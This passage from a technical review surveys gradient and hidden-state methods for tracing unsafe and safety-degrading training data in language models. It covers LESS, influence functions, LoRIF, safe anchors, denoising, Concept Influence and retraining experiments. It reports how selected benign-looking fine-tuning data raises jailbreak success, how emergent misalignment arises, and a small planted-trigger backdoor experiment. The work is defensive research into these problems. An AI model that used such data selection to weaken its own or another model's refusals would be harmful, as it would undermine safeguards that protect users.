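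LESS accounts for the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient according to the size of its recent gradients. Suppose recent gradients have typically had size 3 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. For a new gradient of (3, −1), Adam's update is roughly proportional to (1, −10), so the second parameter moves far more than the first. LESS therefore represents a training example by the update that Adam would make, and a target by its ordinary gradient.

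The other change is random projection, which shrinks the gradients to a manageable size. Each entry of the shorter vector is a sum of all the entries of the original gradient, multiplied by random weights. On average this preserves dot products, and the error falls as the number of entries grows. Pan and colleagues follow LESS in their search for unsafe data and keep 8,192 numbers per example. Their score is

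s(z) = η cos(g(T), g(z))

where g(T) is the gradient of the loss on the whole target set. Since η is the same average learning rate for every example, it has no effect on the ranking.

GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) reduces the gradient by selecting parameters instead of mixing them. It compares gradients only on the "safety-critical" parameters of Llama-2. Xie and colleagues originally built GradSafe to detect unsafe prompts, so they used the gradient of a compliant reply to the prompt. TracIn and LESS use the response in the training data, which makes them better suited in principle to examples with a harmless prompt and a damaging response.

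### Influence functions and curvature

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning models in 2017, estimate what would happen if an example had been left out of training. The training loss can be pictured as a landscape, with the trained model as a ball at the bottom of a valley. Giving one example slightly more weight pushes the ball in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The ball moves further where the ground is nearly flat than where the valley has steep sides.

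The steepness of the sides is the curvature of the loss, and the Hessian H is the matrix that contains it. Its entries measure how quickly the gradient for each parameter changes as the parameters change. The score multiplies by the inverse of this matrix:

s(z, t) = g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. For a target gradient of (2, 1), training example A with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 2, and example B with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. After the correction, A scores 0.5 and B still scores 1, so B now ranks above A.

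A model with billions of parameters has a Hessian with billions of rows and columns, which is far too large to compute or invert. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, use a common approximation,

H ≈ GᵀG + λI

where each row of G is the projected gradient of one training example. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. They then keep only the r directions in which the training gradients are largest overall. With this approximation the influence score is proportional to

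g(t) · g(z) − Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ bᵢ, with wᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

The first part is the ordinary dot product. In the sum, aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of the two gradients along direction i, and σᵢ² adds up the squared components of all training gradients along that direction. If σᵢ² is nine times λ, then wᵢ is 0.9, and the correction cancels 90% of the agreement between z and t in that direction. This discounts whatever a target has in common with most of the training data, which might include ordinary grammar or the usual layout of an answer.

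### Does a ranking need the curvature term?

Reddy and colleagues leave the curvature term out of SimpleLoRIF. They argue that they only need to rank training examples for removal, and that gradient similarity is enough for this. They don't need to predict how far the loss will change or to compare the sizes of scores between models.

This argument would be enough if the correction only rescaled the scores, but the example of A and B shows that it can also change their order. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the simpler ranking is good enough. Reddy and colleagues report ablations that vary the projection size, model size, and number of layers and tokens, but these don't test the ranking.

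Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary text. They took the eight training examples that each method ranked highest for a given text, trained the model for one more step on them, and measured how much more probable the text became. For OLMo 3 7B, the increase was 0.41% with plain dot products and 0.55% with LoGRA, an earlier method that uses the same projected gradients and adds a curvature correction. On the much smaller GPT-2, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), multiplied by 100, was 5.8 without curvature and 31.2 with it. LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, so it depends on the sizes of those scores as well as their order. The OLMo test uses only the top of the ranking, which is closer to what data filtering requires.

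On unsafe data, normalisation seems to matter more than curvature. *DATE-LM* mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked them. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over several collections of unsafe data:

| Gradient score | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.371 |
| DataInf (curvature) | 0.563 | 0.552 | not run |
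| EKFAC (curvature) | 0.571 | 0.609 | not run |
| Cosine similarity | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.627 |

DataInf and EKFAC both approximate the inverse Hessian, and both did at least slightly better than the plain dot product, so curvature helped. But neither normalises the gradients, and simple cosine similarity beat them on both 1B models. The benchmark has no method that combines an inverse Hessian with cosine similarity, so it can't show whether curvature would still help after normalisation. It does support Reddy and colleagues' choice to focus on something other than curvature.

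### Compressing the gradients: LoRIF and SimpleLoRIF

To search a dataset repeatedly, a developer has to store a gradient for every training example. LoRIF greatly reduces the storage these gradients need by taking advantage of how they arise inside the model.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. For each token, a linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights to get an output vector y. The gradient for the weight that connects input k to output j is the k-th entry of x multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes as the j-th entry of y increases. The layer's gradient for one token is the table of these products, and its gradient for a text is the sum of the tables for the text's tokens. For the largest layers of OLMo 3 7B, the table has about 45 million entries.

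LoRIF first applies a two-sided projection, which it takes from LoGRA. It shortens the inputs with one random matrix and the output gradients with another, before multiplying them together:

M(z) = (δY P_out)ᵀ (X P_in)

X holds the inputs for all tokens, and δY holds the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs. SimpleLoRIF uses the random matrices P_in and P_out to shorten each side to 32 numbers, so it can compute M, a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, without building the full table of 45 million.

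LoRIF then replaces M with an approximation made from two vectors:

M ≈ u vᵀ

In this rank-1 factorisation, the entry in row j and column k of the approximation is the j-th entry of u times the k-th entry of v. Storing u and v takes 32 + 32 = 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

The method can compare two examples without rebuilding their tables. The similarity is

s(z, t) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ(z) · u_ℓ(t)) (v_ℓ(z) · v_ℓ(t))

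summed over the layers ℓ. Suppose a training example has u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) in some layer, and a target has u = (2, 0) and v = (1, 1). Their tables are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training example, row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Training example, row 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Target, row 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Target, row 2 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The formula gives (1 × 2 + 2 × 0) × (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 2 × 4 = 8.

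Changing the sign of both u and v leaves the table the same, because the two minus signs cancel, so the similarity should stay the same too. The product of the two dot products stays at 8. Joining u and v into one long vector and taking ordinary dot products would be a mistake, because that adds the two dot products, and their sum would change from 6 to −6.

The formula is also bilinear, so an example's average score against a group of targets equals its score against the average of their tables. This makes a large target set easy to use. Reddy and colleagues use this property to sort their targets into clusters and compare each Tulu 3 example with the centre of the nearest cluster. They compute gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the network), which avoids most of the computation in the backward pass.

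A rank-1 factorisation loses a lot of detail. In OLMo 3 7B, it keeps about 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in attention layers, which move information between tokens, and 31% in the other main type of layer. In Apertus 70B, a larger open model, it keeps 74% and 55%. On GPT-2, factorising the gradients without changing the projection reduced LDS from 31.2 to 18.7.

Li and colleagues accept this loss because it leaves room for a larger projection. Doubling each side of the projected table quadruples the number of entries but only doubles the length of the factors. They found that this improved the scores more than storing four times as many factors would. SimpleLoRIF keeps its table small, so it doesn't get this benefit. In tests on maths data, Reddy and colleagues found that projection size made little difference to how well they could use gradients to detect which questions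 a model had learned to answer. Projection size may matter less for picking out broad groups of examples than for predicting the exact effect of retraining.

Li and colleagues also compared their scores with the measured effect of leaving examples out. They used a training set of 1,024 examples, removed 50 one at a time, and retrained GPT-2 with 50 pairs of random seeds to average out chance differences. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. A correlation this size is useful for ranking a large dataset, but the score of any single example is not very reliable.

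### Safe anchors

He and colleagues ran their test of 100 selected examples with gradients as well as hidden states, and on Dolly as well as Alpaca. Both methods used the same ten harmful answers about illegal activities as targets, and the gradient method also used safe anchors for the same requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat over five runs, with the standard deviation:

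| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| Gradients with safe anchors | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| At random | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |

On Alpaca, the two methods performed about equally well. On Dolly, the gradient method did better, and training on its 100 examples did more damage on average than training on the whole dataset, which gave an ASR of 44.8%. Its results there varied a lot between runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

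The gradient score has the same form as LARF's, a difference between two similarities:

s(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is normalised, g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of the safe ones. Suppose g_harm is (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe is (0.6, 0.8). These are close together, as one might expect from responses to the same requests. Now take three training examples:

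| Gradient of the example | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to safe answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| (0.28, −0.96) | −0.35 | −0.60 | 0.25 |

Ranked only by similarity to the harmful answers, (0.6, 0.8) comes first and (0.28, −0.96) comes last. Using safe anchors reverses this order. The example (0.6, 0.8) has the same direction as the safe answers, so training on it would make refusals more likely. The example (0.28, −0.96) has little in common with either kind of answer, but it pushes the model away from the safe answers more than from the harmful ones.

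The experiments showed a similar problem in practice. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked examples, with and without safe anchors:

| Dataset and score | ASR, highest-ranked 100 | ASR, lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful targets only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, with safe anchors | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful targets only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
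| Dolly, with safe anchors | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Without safe anchors, the Dolly ranking was reversed, so a developer who used it to filter the data would have removed some of the safest examples and kept some of the most damaging. On Alpaca, the examples at both ends of the ranking were dangerous. He and colleagues suspect that similarity to harmful answers alone misses other factors that affect safety, though they don't identify those factors.

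Safe anchors corrected the order on both datasets. The lowest-ranked Alpaca examples were clearly safer than random ones (3.8% compared with 13.0%). The result was weaker on Dolly, where the lowest-ranked examples gave 17.5%, above the 8.2% for random ones, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchors, but Reddy and colleagues found that models trained on Tulu 3 without the examples it ranked highest were harder to attack. Safe anchors may therefore be less important with a target set of 43,469 answers than with ten. However, the two methods also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors.

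He and colleagues compute the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response, because these usually reveal whether the model is refusing or helping. In one series of tests, the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five. Using five harmful answers instead of ten had a larger effect, reducing the ASR to 17.1%, not far above random selection. Reddy and colleagues use the whole text, so they don't risk missing a response that begins harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

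The topic of the targets also mattered. When the targets were ten examples of hate speech instead of illegal activities, the highest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 40.2% and the lowest-ranked gave 11.1%. The safe anchors in this test combined stock refusals with more varied ones. With only stock refusals, the highest-ranked examples gave 34.8%, and with only varied ones they gave 24.1%. The standard deviations were between 12 and 20 percentage points, so these figures are too uncertain to show which refusals work best.

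### Gradients compared with hidden states

Ranking GSM8K problems by gradients put the less safe ones at the top, whereas ranking by hidden states had put the safer ones there. Training on the 100 highest-ranked problems gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the lowest-ranked. Accuracy on maths test questions rose from 18.4% before fine-tuning to 21.0% with the highest-ranked problems and 19.2% with the lowest-ranked. A developer could therefore have kept the safer problems with little loss of accuracy, though all of the accuracy gains were small.

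Gradients don't always outperform hidden states. When He and colleagues used the same selections to train the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the advantage of gradients on Dolly almost disappeared, with an ASR of 64.3% for gradients and 63.1% for hidden states. In the *DATE-LM* test on overtly harmful text, hidden states beat the best gradient method, LESS, on both Llama models, with an AUPRC of 0.759 versus 0.695 on the 1B model and 0.989 versus 0.627 on the 8B model. LESS was slightly ahead only on Pythia.

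The difference between the two kinds of unsafe data may explain much of this pattern. Overtly harmful text differs from ordinary conversation in its content, which hidden states represent well. Finding safety-degrading examples requires detecting their effect on the model. When He and colleagues used hate speech as the target, 32 of the 100 Alpaca examples that gradients ranked highest were maths or unit-conversion questions, including one that asked for the sum of 2 and 6. Such questions have nothing to do with hate speech, but fine-tuning on 100 random maths questions from Alpaca raised the ASR to 56.3%.

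## Choosing the unsafe target examples and reducing noise from neutral text

A similarity ranking depends on its targets as much as on its scoring method. When He and colleagues cut their target set from ten harmful answers to five, the examples they selected did little more damage than random ones. Developers therefore have to decide where to get their targets, how many to use and how to combine them. They also have to account for the harmless words that make up most of an unsafe text.

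### Where targets come from

User reports show a developer real failures of a deployed model, including kinds of harm nobody had anticipated. But the reports arrive slowly and cover only the failures users notice. Someone who receives bad advice on medicine doses, for example, may never realise it was bad. The developer also has to check each report, since some will be mistaken or malicious.

The model's own bad outputs are easier to collect in large numbers, because a developer can sample thousands of responses and keep the worst. They also show the exact behaviour to be explained, so they are the natural choice for tracing a fault after training, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2. They aren't available when a developer screens data before training, because the model that would produce them doesn't exist yet.

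A developer can also take targets from the training set. To find jailbreaking data (examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests), Pan and colleagues screen the training set with Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, have people check the flagged examples, and use the confirmed ones as targets. The classifier can miss most of the unsafe data, as long as it finds enough to start the search. For example, if it finds only 30 of 300 unsafe examples, those 30 may lead to many of the others. This method is less useful for safety-degrading examples, which look harmless to a classifier and to most reviewers.

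Public collections of harmful text are available before any training and can be very large. But they may differ from the developer's data in style, length and language, and someone else decided what counts as harmful.

Pan and colleagues compared two of these sources on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, labeled for toxicity. The AUPRC was 0.047 when the targets were the model's responses and 0.520 when they were confirmed unsafe training examples. They attribute the poor result to the mixture of safe language and unsafe content in the model's responses, but this is probably only part of the reason. The confirmed examples also came from the same dataset as the examples they were meant to find, so they shared its style and typical subjects. A developer whose unsafe examples come from many different sources might benefit less from using confirmed examples as targets.

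Model outputs can still make good targets when the behaviour is simpler. Pan and colleagues used them directly to search for data that caused gender bias, where the outputs were simpler.

### How many targets, and how to combine them

Target sets range from a handful of examples to tens of thousands:

| Work | Targets | How the method combines them |
|---|---|---|
| *Concept Influence* | 1 or 5 of the model's own responses | Average gradient |
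| He and colleagues | 10 answers about illegal activities | Separate matches for hidden states, average for gradients |
| Pan and colleagues | 30 by default | One gradient for the whole set |
| Goodfire | Responses to 150 requests | Average change in hidden states |
| Reddy and colleagues | 43,469 unsafe answers | Nearest cluster centre |

Averaging works well when the targets have a lot in common, but it can hide a rare type of harm. Suppose 29 of 30 targets concern weapons and one concerns insurance fraud. A training example about fraud has a similarity of 0.9 to the fraud target and 0.1 to each of the others, so its average is about 0.13. A harmless example with a similarity of 0.2 to every target ranks above it.

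The developer could instead score each example by its similarity to the closest target. The fraud example then scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.2. But this lets any single target give an example a high score, even a target included by mistake. If one of the 30 is a harmless numbered list, many other numbered lists may rise to the top of the ranking.

Comparing each training example with the nearest cluster centre is a compromise: averaging a stray target with hundreds of others leaves it little effect, but a type of harm with enough examples can still have its own cluster. The method suits a target set as large as the one Reddy and colleagues used. With only ten targets, most clusters would contain one or two examples, and the method would be close to comparing each training example with the nearest target.

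It is less clear how much variety a target set needs. Pan and colleagues varied the number of targets but did not vary the mix while keeping the number fixed. Larger sets also tend to be more varied, so their test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of variety. He and colleagues compared illegal activities with hate speech, but each of their target sets covered only one subject, so their comparison doesn't answer the question either.

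### How neutral text hides the unsafe part

Pan and colleagues' revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral tokens, which only make it fluent or give harmless facts. In an answer about making a poison, the critical tokens might be the few words that name the ingredients and quantities, while the neutral tokens might include "the", "and", "you will need" and a remark about washing glassware. When a method combines all the tokens into one vector, the neutral ones can dominate it.

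Consider a text of 100 tokens, of which 5 are critical and 95 are neutral. Suppose each critical token has the vector (1, 0) and each neutral token has (0, 1), at right angles to it. The average is (0.05, 0.95), and its cosine similarity with the critical direction is

0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.053

A harmless text made of the same neutral tokens has a similarity of 0.999 to this target, so a search would return ordinary prose. If the developer removed 90 of the neutral tokens, leaving 5, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity with the critical direction would rise to 0.71.

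This example is a bad case because all the neutral tokens point the same way. If the 95 neutral tokens were also at right angles to each other, they would partly cancel in the average, and the similarity would be 0.46 instead of 0.053. Real neutral tokens probably fall in between, because common words and standard layouts recur throughout a text but names and facts vary.

Averaging over several targets can also reduce the noise. If 30 targets share the same critical direction but their neutral parts are all at right angles to each other, the similarity between their average and the critical direction is 0.28. With 1,000 such targets, it is 0.86. If the neutral parts are all the same, the similarity stays at 0.053 however many targets are added. This is a good reason to collect targets that show the same harm in different subjects and formats. If the targets show different kinds of harm, though,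 their critical directions may start to cancel as well, which is another reason to use clusters.

Gradient methods reduce noise from neutral tokens without removing it. Many common words are easy to predict, so they add little to the gradient and count for less than they would in an average of hidden states. But an unusual surname or a harmless technical term can be hard to predict and produce a large gradient.

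### Using only the beginning of a response

The simplest remedy is to leave out most of the text. He and colleagues use only the first ten tokens of each response. Under the same assumptions as before, the average over a 300-token response with 5 critical tokens would have a similarity of only 0.017 with the critical direction. If all 5 are among the first ten tokens, averaging over only those ten raises the similarity to 0.71.

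This shortcut suits a search for compliance, but it would miss an insecure line near the end of a program or a gender stereotype in the third paragraph of a letter of recommendation. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* also argues that the signals from He and colleagues' gradient matching are noisy and that the method scales poorly as outputs get longer.

Safe anchors can also cancel neutral content, but only if the refusal contains it too. A refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer and includes none of its harmless facts.

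### Denoising both the targets and the training examples

The revised paper proposes Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), which reduces the influence of neutral tokens in both the targets and the training examples. DRA can be applied to methods based on hidden states or gradients. The paper reports that it made these methods significantly better at finding jailbreaks and gender bias.

Cleaning only the targets leaves much of the problem in place. Take a target and an unsafe training example, each with 5 critical tokens and 95 neutral ones. The critical tokens point the same way in both, but the neutral tokens of the two texts are at right angles:

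| What the method cleans | Target | Training example | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | (0.05, 0, 0.95) | 0.003 |
| Target only | (1, 0, 0) | (0.05, 0, 0.95) | 0.053 |
| Both | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Even a perfectly clean target has a similarity of only 0.053 to the training example, because the example is itself mostly neutral text. People can clean a few dozen targets by hand but not a million training examples, so the method needs an automatic way to decide which tokens matter.

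That decision is difficult because few words are dangerous in themselves. "Bleach" and "ammonia" are critical in instructions for making a toxic gas but neutral in a list of cleaning products. A list of forbidden words would also miss harmful text in ordinary language, such as advice to stop taking insulin. Hidden states can help because they reflect the context, but for the same reason, harmless sentences after a dangerous one can look unsafe, as Wu and colleagues noticed.

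This approach is harder to apply to safety-degrading examples. For example, a list of healthy breakfasts has no critical tokens in the usual sense. If the list weakens refusals through its format, the method should keep the numbers and line breaks, even though they look like noise.

### Replacing the target's wording with a concept

*Concept Influence* measures how much a training example would strengthen a concept, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", inside the model. An ordinary influence function instead measures how much the example would raise the probability of a particular target text, so it gives weight to every word in that text.

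The paper reviews several reasons to distrust matching by text. One is a 2022 study in which Akyürek and colleagues traced facts a model had learned back to its training data. They found that BM25, a search formula based on shared words, could match or beat influence-based methods.

The concept is a direction v in the space of hidden states. For a text x whose hidden state at a chosen layer is a(x), the strength of the concept is the dot product

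f_v(x) = v · a(x)

The score uses the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the loss on the target:

s(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

As before, g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and H is the Hessian. The minus sign makes the score positive when training on z strengthens the concept, because a training step moves the parameters against the gradient. For example, if ∇f_v(x) is (2, 1), g(z) is (−1, 0.5), and we ignore the Hessian, the score is −(−2 + 0.5) = 1.5. At a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on z changes the parameters by +0.01 and −0.005, which raises the concept's strength by 0.015.

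The method still needs a target text x, because the gradient of f_v depends on x. The researchers generated responses with the fine-tuned model, had an LLM judge rate them for the trait, and used the one or five highest-rated responses as targets. But a harmless phrase in x now affects the score only through its effect on the hidden state along v.

### Cheaper versions of Concept Influence

The researchers also show how faster methods follow from this formula through a series of simplifications:

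1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves out the curvature correction.
2. Assume that pushing the hidden state of the training example in some direction has the same effect on the hidden state of the target text. The score becomes −v · ∇ₐℓ(z), where ∇ₐℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to its hidden state.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between two hidden states, one for the response in the training data (y) and one for the response the model would have given itself (y′). This gives Projection Difference, v · [a(y) − a(y′)].
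4. Leave out the model's own response. This gives Vector Filter, v · a(y), which only requires reading the text.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Projection Difference, which has the same form as the score that Zhang and colleagues use for compliance. The derivation connects hidden-state scores to the effects of training, which similarity alone does not do. But the second step assumes away how changes carry over from one text to another. This is a large part of the question, since whether learning from a maths mistake affects how the model talks about revenge depends on it. The third step is also only a rough substitution.

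Another weakness of Vector Filter is that it gives a high score to any text that expresses the concept, even if the model would have written the same thing without training.

### Testing the methods on four datasets

The main experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from a narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express hostile views when asked about something else. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025.

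The researchers used four synthetic datasets, each half benign and half misaligned:

| Dataset | Example prompt | Benign response | Misaligned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Does Germany have too much influence in the EU? | Sets out several views | Invents leaked documents about a German plot |
| Medical advice | Can I sometimes skip my insulin? | Warns of serious complications | Suggests skipping every third dose |
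| Code | Write a subscription form | Handles user input safely | Lets an attacker alter the database query |
| Maths | 48 clips in April and half as many in May: how many in total? | 72 | 144 |

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B for one pass over each dataset. An LLM judge then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy. They used persona vectors as the concept directions, which Chen and colleagues compute by subtracting the average hidden state of responses without a trait from the average for responses with it.

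The researchers ranked the training data with each of ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. They then removed different amounts of data from the top of each ranking and retrained the model, which should weaken the trait if the ranking was right. They also removed data from the bottom and kept the top, which should strengthen the trait.

All the methods found examples that affected the trait. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that a method ranked highest could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For example, Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the full code dataset, but roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Since half of every dataset was misaligned, this means that some misaligned examples had much more effect than others, which a label of "safe" or "unsafe" would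 not show.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which need less compute, beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data was close in subject to the test questions. They did worse when the training data was less directly related to the questions. On the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than the methods that use gradients. Both methods assume that a change in one text carries over to another, which is probably less accurate when the texts are less closely related.

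The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. Concept Influence and Projection Difference both beat influence functions in every setting, but Projection Difference was best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5 before training, so comparing each training response with the model's own response helps identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

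On Llama, influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods based on concept directions, and Vector Filter did well. The code data caused no misalignment in Llama, so there was nothing for the methods to trace. Using five target responses instead of one made little difference on either model.

The rankings also suggest that the choice of target matters. Concept Influence computes gradients in much the same way as ordinary influence functions, but its scores generally correlated more strongly with those of the two less compute-intensive methods that use the same concept direction. The correlation between the two gradient methods was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three datasets and lower on the medical advice dataset.

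### What the concept changes in the results

Neutral text can distort the results of an ordinary influence function. For example, after training on the opinions data, Qwen answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market, but the answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech.

To see what kinds of training data each method linked to this answer, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe each feature in a few words. The features that ordinary influence functions ranked highest included "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences". Those that Concept Influence ranked highest concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of their influence came from the misaligned half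 of the data.

The researchers then removed all the training examples associated with the most influential features and retrained the model. Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than ordinary influence functions did, with the largest difference when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. This result supports the comparison of features, but it comes from only one model and dataset.

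They also tried the methods on OASST1, a public collection of over 10,000 conversation trees written by people, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% of the data, according to Vector Filter, gave the same MTBench score and an evil score of 0.8.

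The method that used the least compute did best on the most realistic dataset. However, the evil scores were all very low on a scale of 100. A toxic message in OASST1 also probably resembles the "evil" direction quite closely, while a maths mistake that makes a model evil is much harder to recognise.

### Finding and checking a concept direction

Developers sometimes suspect that a dataset has changed a model without knowing what the change is. *Concept Influence* includes a small experiment on this problem with a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained the model to produce hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They used crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but can work on several layers at once, to find features that emerged during this training.

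They used these new features in place of a known concept and searched for the training examples that had caused them. The best version reached an AUPRC of 0.946, even though the method used no information about the trigger or the hostile responses. The model is tiny and the planted behaviour is very distinctive, so it is unclear whether this would work for a subtle change in a large model.

A direction may represent something other than the intended concept, whether a developer finds it or builds it from examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studied classifiers that detect concepts such as "stripes", "woman" and "building" from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained some without any examples of the concept itself, and these learned to recognise things that tend to occur alongside it. They were still 74% accurate on average across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for classifiers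 trained in the normal way.

An "evil" direction could have the same fault. If most of the evil responses used to find it are dramatic and most of the ordinary ones are calm, the direction may partly represent drama, and a filter based on it would remove harmless thrillers. High accuracy on similar examples would not reveal this. Steering, which Goodfire used on OLMo 2, is a better check because it shows how the direction changes the model's answers.

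## Removing the flagged examples and retraining

Once a method has ranked the training examples, the developer still has five things to do:

1. Choose a cut-off K, the number of top-ranked examples to act on.
2. Read a sample of those examples.
3. Remove them, or correct their responses or labels.
4. Retrain the model, starting from its state before it saw any of the data.
5. Measure its safety, its capability and its over-refusal (how often it refuses harmless requests), and compare it with a model that lost the same number of examples at random.

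The comparison with random removal matters because removing any examples can change a model. For instance, fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so a model trained on less of it may be slightly safer for that reason alone.

### Choosing the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on whether the developer wants to find unsafe examples or to change how the model behaves. Suppose 1,000 examples in a million are unsafe, and the developer removes the top 20%, or 200,000. Even if all 1,000 are among them, precision is 1,000 / 200,000 = 0.5%, and 199,000 safe examples are also removed. If the data contains U unsafe examples and the developer removes K examples, precision cannot exceed U / K.

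A developer who wants to find the unsafe examples should therefore keep K fairly close to U. At K = 2,000, precision can reach 50%, and a small team can read the whole list. Removing 200,000 examples only makes sense if the developer suspects that high-scoring examples each weaken refusals a little, even if a reviewer would call almost none of them unsafe. The developer has to retrain the model without those examples to test this.

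Detecting bad training examples more accurately does not always make filtering more effective. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a moderation classifier, identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for an influence function. But filtering with WildGuard reduced misalignment no more than filtering with the influence function.

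In the main experiment, every training example was bad career advice, so the label "unsafe" would have applied to all of them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of open-ended questions. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, because the remaining examples were more damaging on average.

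Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment was about 20 percentage points above the random baseline for the top tenth and 20 points below it for the bottom tenth. In between, it fell gradually, though not at every step. Such a ranking has no natural cutoff, so the developer has to weigh each further gain in safety against the loss of more data.

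### Inspecting a sample

Reading a sample is a good way to set the cut-off when the harm is visible in the text. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 random examples from the top 2,000 and finds 60 unsafe ones. Precision is then about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. If another 200 from ranks 2,001 to 4,000 contain only 4 unsafe ones, doubling the cut-off would remove 2,000 more examples, of which only about 40 would be unsafe.

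A reviewer can't identify safety-degrading examples by reading them, because they look harmless. The reviewer can still find that the top of the ranking is full of valuable examples, such as refusals the developer wants to keep.

Knowing why an example scored highly would help reviewers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) fits a simple linear model that predicts refusal from 75 labelled features of the hidden states. It then estimates how one training step on an example would change each feature's weight. A reviewer can see, for example, that a training pair meant to teach one kind of refusal mostly affects an unrelated feature. Retraining Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without such pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

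However, that set had only 200 pairs, and the linear model predicts refusal only roughly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions were correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### Making the comparison fair

Some studies have found that removing flagged data changed nothing, so a developer can't assume that a ranking works because it looks plausible. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, because their random starting values or the order of their training examples differ. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, combining four random starting points with three data orders.

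Training on a filtered dataset also takes fewer steps, which alone could make the model safer. Repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of steps hardly changed the results.

### SafeTulu: removing a fifth of a large dataset

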